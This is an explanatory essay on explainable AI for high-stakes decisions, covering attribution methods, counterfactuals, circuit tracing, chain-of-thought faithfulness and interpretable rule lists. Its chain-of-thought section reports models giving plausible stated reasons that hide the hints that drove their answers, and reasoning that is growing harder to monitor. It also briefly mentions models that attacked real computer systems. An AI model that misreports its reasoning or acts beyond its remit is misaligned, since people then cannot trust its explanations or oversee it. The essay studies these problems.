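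Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that facts ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. The disagreement was generally stronger on a set of loan applications with twenty facts each. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

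They also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

The two explanations can disagree even if both are calculated correctly. LIME describes how the loan applicant's score would move if her details changed slightly, while SHAP describes how her score came to differ from a baseline, so they may rank her debt and her years differently. But someone who reads both lists as "the reasons" will think that at least one is wrong. The same paper cites research showing that people can manipulate such explanations.

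*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded by training networks so that different explanation methods would agree about them. This may make the explanations less confusing for an engineer, but two methods can agree on a ranking of the inputs that misleads its reader.

### What an attribution can't tell the applicant

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more damaging result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. An applicant who learns that her ratio received an attribution of 0.4 can't safely infer that paying off some debt would lower her score, although she will probably assume it would.

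Two networks that use only the ratio could both give a score of −0.1 at the baseline ratio of 0.25 and 0.3 at the applicant's ratio of 0.375, so the ratio would receive an attribution of 0.4 in both. In the first network, the score rises steadily between those ratios. In the second, it rises to 0.6 at a ratio of 0.30 and then falls. Under the second network, cutting her ratio from 0.375 to 0.35 would raise her score to 0.4, a worse result for her. She cannot tell from the attribution which network produced her score.

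The theorem extends this to every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each input, each share depends only on that input's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties. For any such method, any attribution and any pattern of how the score responds near the applicant, some model has both that attribution and that pattern, so no rule for reading attributions can beat guessing across all models. The proof assumes that the models are as flexible as ordinary neural networks (the problem does not arise for linear models) and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question.

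Since this is a worst case, explanation methods might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to predict whether raising an input slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. The accuracy of SHAP and Integrated Gradients was close to that of random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the tables, but no better than guessing on images.

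In the loan network, the applicant's years in the job receive 0 against the second baseline, yet nine more months in the job would get her the loan. Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who, in a study of cancer trials, mistakenly took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival.

This is a reason to be cautious about ratings of the methods. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives SHAP 5 out of 5 for leaving out only irrelevant inputs, provided that the software computes the values exactly. LIME gets 2, and 1 for stability because its random sampling can change the answer. These scores are the researchers' judgments after reading the literature, and SHAP's 5 is hard to reconcile with the exact 0 for the applicant's years.

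Some critics now want to abandon post-hoc explanation. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by about fifty researchers, argue that such explanation is close to paradoxical. If a simple model imitated the network perfectly, the network would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the explanation. Otherwise, the explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. They would rather have experts verify a system's outputs. The argument has some force against LIME, although LIME is only meant to imitate the network near one case, where one can measure the misfit. The argument doesn't apply to explanations that involve no imitation.

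To find out what happens when an input changes, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing it and running the network, as often as necessary. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't jump suddenly, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of cases in which a small change matters, without false alarms. That is too many runs for a person to do by hand, but a computer can do them very quickly for a small network.

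### Searching for an acceptance

Counterfactual search puts this kind of question directly. When engineers train a network, they hold the past cases fixed and adjust the weights. Wachter and colleagues did the reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the applicant. Their search looks for an altered applicant x′ that minimizes

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new score is from the target y′. For the loan network, y′ is 0, the highest score the bank accepts. The second term is the distance between the altered applicant and the real one. The software raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

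The result then depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies among past cases (the median distance from the median), then adding up the results. Suppose the typical variation is 0.05 for the ratio and 2 for years in the job. The applicant's ratio would have to fall by 0.0375, a distance of 0.75, or her years in the job would have to rise by 0.75, a distance of 0.375. The search would therefore select waiting nine months. At a bank whose customers have all started work recently, the typical variation in years might be 0.5. Waiting would then be a distance of 1.5, and the search would select paying off debt instead.

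They tried several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each student, they searched for changes to these inputs that would have produced an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search changed one student's grade average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the distance described above, it kept his grades the same and raised his exam score from 18.3 to 34.9. For the two Black students in the sample, the search also changed their race to white.

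The students can't act on that answer, but it shows that the network's prediction for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. It describes only one change that would produce a different result, and another such change may involve race.

Counterfactuals have several advantages. The applicant doesn't need the weights, and anyone who can run the network can check the answer without them. "With payments of 810 a month, you would have been accepted" is also exactly true of the network, whereas LIME's formula is an approximation. The choice of distance affects which counterfactual she hears about, but not whether it is true. The counterfactual also tells her what to change. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote, adds that the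 form is easy to understand, since children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about what might have been.

Counterfactual explanations are less useful for images than for other inputs. The closest image that gets a different label usually looks identical to the original, so people learn nothing from the counterfactual even though it is true.

Even for loans, one case has many counterfactuals. The applicant could pay less, wait, find a guarantor or combine changes, for instance by cutting her payments to 850 and waiting four months. The bank decides which to put in its letter. Software that offers several at once, such as DiCE, gives her more choice, but Sovrano and colleagues rate DiCE 1 out of 5 for stability because a second run may produce different suggestions.

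She also can't act on all of them. She can't choose to be older, and changing one fact often changes another. With debts of 900 a month, an income of 2,667 would bring her ratio low enough, so she might take a new job that pays 2,700. But that would reset her time in the job to zero and raise her score from 0.3 to about 1.17. The counterfactual was true because it held her years in the job fixed, but following it in the most obvious way would leave her worse off. Later researchers have therefore proposed searching for actions instead of altered facts, using a model of what each action would cause. To build such a model, a bank would have to know a lot about its applicants' lives.

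Huang and Grote point out that the counterfactuals that help a person get a different decision next time, which involve facts she can change, rarely help her challenge this one. For a challenge she needs counterfactuals about facts that shouldn't have counted, such as race or sex, which she mostly can't change. Testing each characteristic separately isn't enough, because a model might reject a Black woman who would have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 1,023 different combinations. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own, so that they don't have to rely on the ones the decision-maker selects.

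### Whether the refusal was wrong

Suppose the applicant learns that the network accepts people like her who pay 810 a month and refuses those who pay 811. She might argue that such similar people deserve the same decision, so the network must have made a mistake. If they do deserve the same decision, she is right, but the mistake could be the acceptance. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, proves that the same is true whenever a counterfactual conflicts with a correct intuition about similar cases.

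LIME helps her even less. If its coefficients implied that extra debt improves an applicant's chances, she could infer that some nearby scores are inaccurate, though perhaps no decision would be wrong. The intuition that near-identical applicants should be treated alike is also often mistaken. A bank that lends to people of 18 but not of 17, for example, has a good reason to treat them differently.

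The three researchers find three kinds of evidence that would oblige a bank, by its own standards, to reverse a refusal. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trained 100 networks in the same way, differing only in arbitrary settings such as the random starting values, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 accept her. If refusal is the right decision given her details, 30 of the networks are wrong about her, and if acceptance is right, 70 are, so a network picked at random had at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong.

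This figure describes how reliable the bank's procedure is for people like her. It doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if the 70 are right, so was the network that refused her. The figure seems enough to justify having a person review the refusal, though perhaps not to reverse it automatically.

Another kind of evidence is an error in the applicant's file. If the network refused one of the nurses whose payroll records had the wrong starting date, but accepts her once someone corrects it, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own network. The researchers propose giving people access to the inputs and letting them rerun the model with corrections. Such a rerun is a counterfactual, but the nurse chooses which input to change and can prove the corrected value with a contract.

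The last kind is a relevant fact that was not among the network's inputs, such as a signed agreement that doubles her salary next month. The agreement can't affect the network's output, so she has to persuade a loan officer.

### The same methods on the rule list

None of these methods requires a neural network, and most of their faults remain when they are applied to a rule-based system. Guidotti and colleagues include hard-coded expert systems among the black boxes they aim to explain. A bank that keeps its rules secret leaves applicants in much the same position as one that uses a network.

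A refusal by the bank's rule list counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0. Against the baseline with a ratio of 0.25, 8 years and a guarantor, the list refuses only once all three facts have switched to the applicant's. The fact switched last therefore gets the 1, and each fact averages a third over all orders. Against the baseline with 3 years and no guarantor, the ratio gets 1 and the other two facts get 0. The ranking depends on the baseline, as it did for the network. With the second baseline, her years in the job again get 0, although 5 years would have got her accepted.

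LIME does worse on the rule list than on the network. Everyone who closely resembles the applicant is also refused, so if the invented applicants stay close to her, every coefficient is zero. If they range more widely, LIME's coefficients imply that each percentage point of debt slightly affects the decision, when in fact only the step from 35% to 36% changes it. Krishna and colleagues also found that explanation methods disagreed about models made of decision trees and about logistic regression, one of the simplest learned models.

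Counterfactuals are still exactly true for the rule list, at 840 a month or 5 years in the job, but there are still several of them, and a better-paid job would still reset the applicant's years in the job. But with the rule list, the bank can compare any of these explanations with the rules themselves, and send her R1 and R2 instead. Sending her the formulas for h1 and h2 would be just as honest, but she would have to work out what they mean.

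## Explaining a neural network from its internals and from its own words

To find out what h2 means, the applicant could run a few hundred invented people through the formulas and list those for whom h2 was above zero. All of them would have under 5 years in the job and no guarantor. She could then test whether h2 mattered to her own refusal by setting it to zero and changing nothing else. Her score would fall from 0.3 to −0.1, and the bank would accept her.

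Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, do much the same with networks of billions of parameters. They look for the cases that activate some internal quantity, propose a name for it, and change the quantity to see whether the output changes as the name would lead them to expect. In a large network, the hard part is deciding which quantities to name.

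### Why a complete trace explains little

Anyone with a neural network's weights can print every multiplication behind an output. Naming the network's units (its neurons) one at a time often fails to make sense of those calculations, because one unit may respond to several things and one concept may involve many units. This arrangement is called a *distributed representation*.

Even the loan network mixes concepts a little. The applicant's h1 is 0.4, but it would also be 0.4 for someone with a debt ratio of 0.325 and 1 year in the job, or a ratio of 0.40 and 4 years. So the debt ratio can't be worked out from h1 alone. Time in the job also affects both h1 and h2. In language models, a concept that people can recognize is typically a combination of "extremely many neurons", according to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda.

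For several years the leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units and so has to make them share. Suppose two units have to represent three facts about an applicant:

| Fact | Unit A | Unit B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a payment | 1 | 0 |
| Moved recently | 0 | 1 |
| Self-employed | 1 | 1 |

Unit A now responds to two unrelated facts, missed payments and self-employment. Reading both units together usually shows which is true. But someone who has missed a payment and moved recently gives 1 and 1, the same reading as someone who is self-employed. If few people have both missed a payment and moved recently, the sharing reduces the network's accuracy only slightly.

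### Recovering parts with names

A *sparse dictionary* tries to undo this sharing. It is a second network that rebuilds the first one's activations from a much longer list of patterns, or *features*, with a penalty for using many at once. Training minimizes

‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ·P(a)

where x is the list of activations, dᵢ is the pattern for feature i, aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and P grows as more features become active. Given the activations 1 and 1, the dictionary can use "self-employed" alone or "missed a payment" and "moved recently" together. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty favours the single feature. That is the right answer for most people and the wrong one for the rare applicant who missed a payment and moved.

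The features have no labels, so a researcher, or now often another AI model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a name. Dictionaries also miss a good deal of what is in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a language model's performance suffers when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces its real activations at a single layer. The altered model usually predicted text no better than one trained with a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

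*Circuit tracing* links features into a path from the input to the output. The version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic works as follows:

1. They train a replacement model, in which features stand in for the original network's neurons.
2. They run it on one prompt and add correction terms, so that it gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.
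3. They compute how much each feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection.
4. They remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They return to the original network, suppress one group, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Step 3 uses the same kind of multiplication that produced h1's value in the loan network, where the ratio contributed 3 and the years contributed −0.6.

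Each step loses something. Without the correction terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer language model chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the test left out easily predicted words. The correction terms close that gap, but nobody can interpret them. Removing minor features typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but the remaining graph may still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The method also leaves out *attention*, the mechanism that selects which earlier words to draw on. A graph can therefore show what information the network moved from one word to another, but not why the network moved it.

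### One diagnosis, step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from October 2024. One prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. When asked for one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances".

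A doctor would suspect preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight. The word doesn't appear in the prompt, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model had reached that diagnosis internally or had just matched the symptoms to a likely next phrase. They found this path:

- Features for pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests became active.
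- Together these activated features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure.
- They also activated features for a rival diagnosis, disease of the gallbladder and bile ducts.
- The preeclampsia features activated features for further signs of that condition, including visual problems and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers.

The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for other symptoms of preeclampsia weakened, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped to produce the original answer, because suppressing a mere by-product would not have changed it.

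The result resembles the explanation a doctor got by typing WHY in MYCIN, in which symptoms led to a hypothesis and the hypothesis led to a question. MYCIN could display its own rules immediately, but these researchers first had to label and group the features. They report that the overall picture usually becomes clear within one to two hours, and that the tests take additional time.

Another medical prompt was harder to interpret. It described a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which is sensible because the answer helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply. The graph contained features for both conditions, but the symptoms in the prompt were only weakly connected to the features for a blockage. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

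The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

A graph may also show the wrong path. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the kind of replacement model used here on a toy network whose workings were known. The replacement could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs, and the penalty for using many features encouraged this. In another of the Anthropic examples, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which might be real or might be an artifact of the replacement model. The evidence for the path through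 Texas is stronger, because when the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones in the original model, it answered "Sacramento".

### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

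For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (*dense*) models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The part responsible had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

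Another model had to decide whether a list in the code needed one closing bracket or two. The researchers found that it estimated the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This implied that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, which is what happened. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The explanation predicted a mistake nobody had yet seen, which is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

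Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Explaining each of three circuits took a researcher about a day, though the circuits handled only brackets, quotation marks and variable types. The group also began using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark.

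A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

### How much researchers can explain in 2026

The most optimistic results come from studying the original neurons of ordinary dense models, without any dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reported on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model with 32 billion parameters. The audit counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that roughly 90% of these had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In 2023,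 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, though the two projects used different standards.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then checked whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons would be active. They also found that most weak activations hardly matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) highlights their finding that removing the weakest 92% of activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The reply also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for those companies' unpublished models.

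The news site Newsroom America (2026) reported the reactions of two other researchers who were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work.

These numbers conflict less than they appear to. Someone could have accurate one-line descriptions of 90% of a network's neurons and still not know how thousands of them combined to produce one answer. Hilton's figure concerns the workings as a whole, and it depends heavily on what counts as understanding.

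As of December 2026, nobody can fully explain a frontier model's decision from its internals. For some decisions, researchers can identify a few intermediate steps and show by experiment that these affected the result. They can't say in advance which decisions those will be, or how much they have missed. If such a model refused an applicant, researchers might find that a feature for "unstable employment" contributed to the refusal, but they couldn't assure her that nothing improper also contributed.

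Two of the largest research groups have given up full explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, and now picks problems where partial understanding is already useful. Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes that shift mainly to urgent safety work, such as finding out why models had attacked real computer systems, so it doesn't show that the team considers full explanation impossible.

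### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Researchers can label a feature "preeclampsia" because doctors already have the concept, but a network may also have learned concepts that people lack, and no existing word would describe those features. The chess program AlphaZero is a good place to look for such concepts because it learned only by playing against itself, without human games. Even so, an earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many familiar human concepts in its network.

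Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for unfamiliar ones. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and some that it rejected, and recorded the network's activations along each. They then searched for a list of weights v, as sparse as possible, such that

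v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Such a v picks out something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of, and the researchers treated it as a candidate concept.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar. The researchers used each one to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet play such positions well, and kept only those it learned from. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped any that human games could explain as well as AlphaZero's own games.

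Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

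In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further to attack, then retreated to that same square after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. The detour is worthwhile because the pawn's advance weakens Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead.

The study is small, and the grandmasters may have done better on the new puzzles only because those were easier or because they had learned to expect strange moves. To control for general learning, the study also trained the earlier version of AlphaZero on random positions, and it improved less, but no grandmaster studied random positions. Still, the results suggest that people, or at least the best players in the world, can learn some of what a network has learned.

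A concept that people can learn from a network can't necessarily be put into words. The grandmasters learned from examples, and the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. An applicant might likewise learn to predict a bank's decisions after seeing a hundred of them, but a refusal letter has to state a reason.

### When a model gives its own reasons

A language model can give a reason for its answer when asked, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* reads like the explanation that h1 and h2 lack. A chain of thought is faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

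Lindsey and colleagues compared some of these statements with the model's internals. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path inside the network estimated that the answer was near 92, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. According to the researchers, the model learned to add through one process and separately learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions.

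That description came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can be part of the computation, since the model takes its own earlier text as input for each new word. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph confirmed that the model calculated it. Another required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but the model can't calculate that cosine directly. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph indicated that it had obtained this by dividing 4 by 5, so its written reasoning would arrive at whatever answer the user suggested.

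Tracing each case like this is slow, so in larger studies researchers introduce a known influence instead. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites the best-known experiment of this type, by Chen and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so readers can't treat detail as evidence of faithfulness.

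Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of those cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. When the hint was an answer the user suggested, the average rate was 53.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

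The rates depend partly on the classification method. In related work, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates also depend on which text is examined. A simple keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. The person affected by a decision would normally receive only the final answer.

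Suppose the bank has a language model read each application, and a branch manager has added the note "I'd refuse this one" to one of them. Without the note, the model accepts the applicant. With it, the model refuses her and writes that a debt ratio of 0.375 is too high. The ratio was the same both times, so it can't have changed the decision. But the reason is plausible, and she might spend a year paying off debt because of it.

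An expert system's trace can't go wrong in this way. When MYCIN displayed rule 543, it was applying that rule, and the consultation would have gone differently without it. Its explanation was a printout of the computation, whereas a language model's explanation is another output of the network that itself needs explaining. The closest equivalent to MYCIN's guarantee is to edit the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied considerably between tasks.

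Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to an auditor. If 50 of 1,000 reasoning texts mention an applicant's nationality, the bank has a problem, even if the other 950 don't mention it. The danger is in assuming that a model didn't use a factor because its reasoning doesn't mention it, and this danger may be growing. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

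### A limit in principle or of present methods

Cammarata makes the best case that neural networks are hard to interpret only because researchers lack the right methods. He began by returning to InceptionV1, the image-recognition network from which researchers took their first examples of superposition. He now thinks that one famous neuron, which seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of cats' faces and the fronts of cars, detects a V shape that both have. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99% to 100% were after he retrained it with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same.

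Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they lack room, the small versions should have mixed them the most. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car. So the old examples of mixing may have resulted from poor designs and weak tools, both of which improve. He calls this a working hypothesis, and image networks may not be a reliable guide to language models.

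The best argument on the other side applies even if every unit might one day have a name. Suppose a network's score of 0.3 for an applicant is the sum of 3,000 contributions of 0.0001 each, all accurately labeled. No ten of them account for even 1% of the score. Any reason short enough for a letter would leave out nearly everything that produced the refusal, and better tools wouldn't shorten the list. Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Lindsey and colleagues similarly thought that only an overwhelmingly large graph could faithfully describe the mechanisms of the model they studied. In some chess endgames, every step is already known but nobody can summarize the plan.

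Cammarata's evidence doesn't answer this, because it concerns what the units mean, not how many a decision requires. But nobody has shown that any decision of a language model lacks a short and faithful explanation, and a large graph may contain a simple main path, as in the preeclampsia case. The answer probably differs between tasks. A loan decision uses few facts, and much of what determines repayment isn't in the file, so thousands of contributions may have little to capture. The bracket experiment suggests how to find out. If researchers could describe a lending network in a page and predict from that page which applicants it would wrongly refuse, the missing detail would hardly matter.

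## Whether an opaque model has to be used at all

If researchers could describe a lending network accurately on one page, the bank could lend by that page and drop the network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks such a page usually exists. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues roughly as follows:

1. For high-stakes decisions on structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for things people understand, a readable model is usually about as accurate as an opaque one.
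2. Post-hoc explanations of opaque models are unreliable.
3. Institutions should therefore use the readable model.

A readable model here is one that a person can follow, such as a short rule list, a small decision tree or a point score. It can still be a learned system.

Rudin argues against post-hoc explanations because a simple model that imitates a network for 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and even a perfect imitation may use different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict rearrest. The formula depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a formula can use race to reproduce a score that doesn't use it.

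This criticism applies to LIME but not to counterfactuals. Rudin faults counterfactuals because the best change for a person may depend on facts outside the file, which makes them less useful but not unreliable. However, her conclusion doesn't need such a strong premise. If two models are equally accurate and people can read only one of them, the bank has little reason to choose the other, so most of the argument depends on whether the readable model is as accurate.

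### Why a good simple model often exists

The *Rashomon set* for a dataset contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best achievable, say within one percentage point. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the name in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Many different models can be equally accurate when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose the bank tests its rule list and its network on 1,000 past loans, and they disagree about 40 borrowers. If those 40 were as likely to repay as to default, because repayment depended on illnesses and layoffs, each model is right about roughly 20 of them and the two are equally accurate. If the facts in the file had determined the outcome and all 40 defaulted, the model that predicted this would be four percentage points more accurate.

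Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why a large set of accurate models probably includes a simple one. Each model can be pictured as a curve. If a wiggly curve and all the curves within a certain distance of it predict well, then some of those neighbours are smoother, and the smoothest may be simple enough to read. Noise also makes complicated models perform worse on new cases, because they fit accidents in the old ones, which leads analysts towards simpler types of model. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measured the share of models that were nearly optimal on 19 datasets and found that it was larger for simpler types.

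The argument assumes that simple models can approximate complicated ones reasonably well and that the data are noisy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) finds that most real tabular datasets seem to have large Rashomon sets, but notes that it is easy to construct data for which the set is tiny. So the theory gives the bank a reason to search for a readable model, but no guarantee of finding one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes easy ways to tell in advance whether the search is likely to succeed. One promising sign, according to Rudin, is that very different methods perform about equally well on the same data.

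### Three rules for predicting rearrest

The best-known example comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Their program, CORELS, looks for the rule list that minimizes

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 fewer mistakes in a training set of about 6,200 people. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS skips whole families of lists after proving that they can't contain the best one. When it finishes, it has proved that no list built from the same conditions scores better.

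The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and the task was to predict whether each would face a new charge within two years. A typical list was:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
- If the person is 21 or 22 and has 2 or 3 prior offences, predict yes.
- If the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

In tests on people left out of the training data, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information, was right 66.0% of the time. Results varied by almost two percentage points from one test to the next, so the difference is too small to show that either is more accurate.

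The tie with COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is opaque because it is kept secret. The other learned models in the same experiment, which included random forests (collections of many decision trees that vote), are a better comparison. Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in accuracy there either, although they ran most of these methods on default settings and didn't include a neural network. Every method was wrong about roughly a third of the people, which suggests that the data are very noisy, and Rudin's theory predicts a tie on such data.

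The list was no fairer than COMPAS. Both wrongly predicted new charges much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. But because the list uses only age, sex and prior offences, people can see a possible reason for the disparity, which is that Black defendants in the data averaged 4.4 past crimes and white defendants 2.6. People can then argue about whether past crimes should count for so much.

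### Credit, medicine and tabular foundation models

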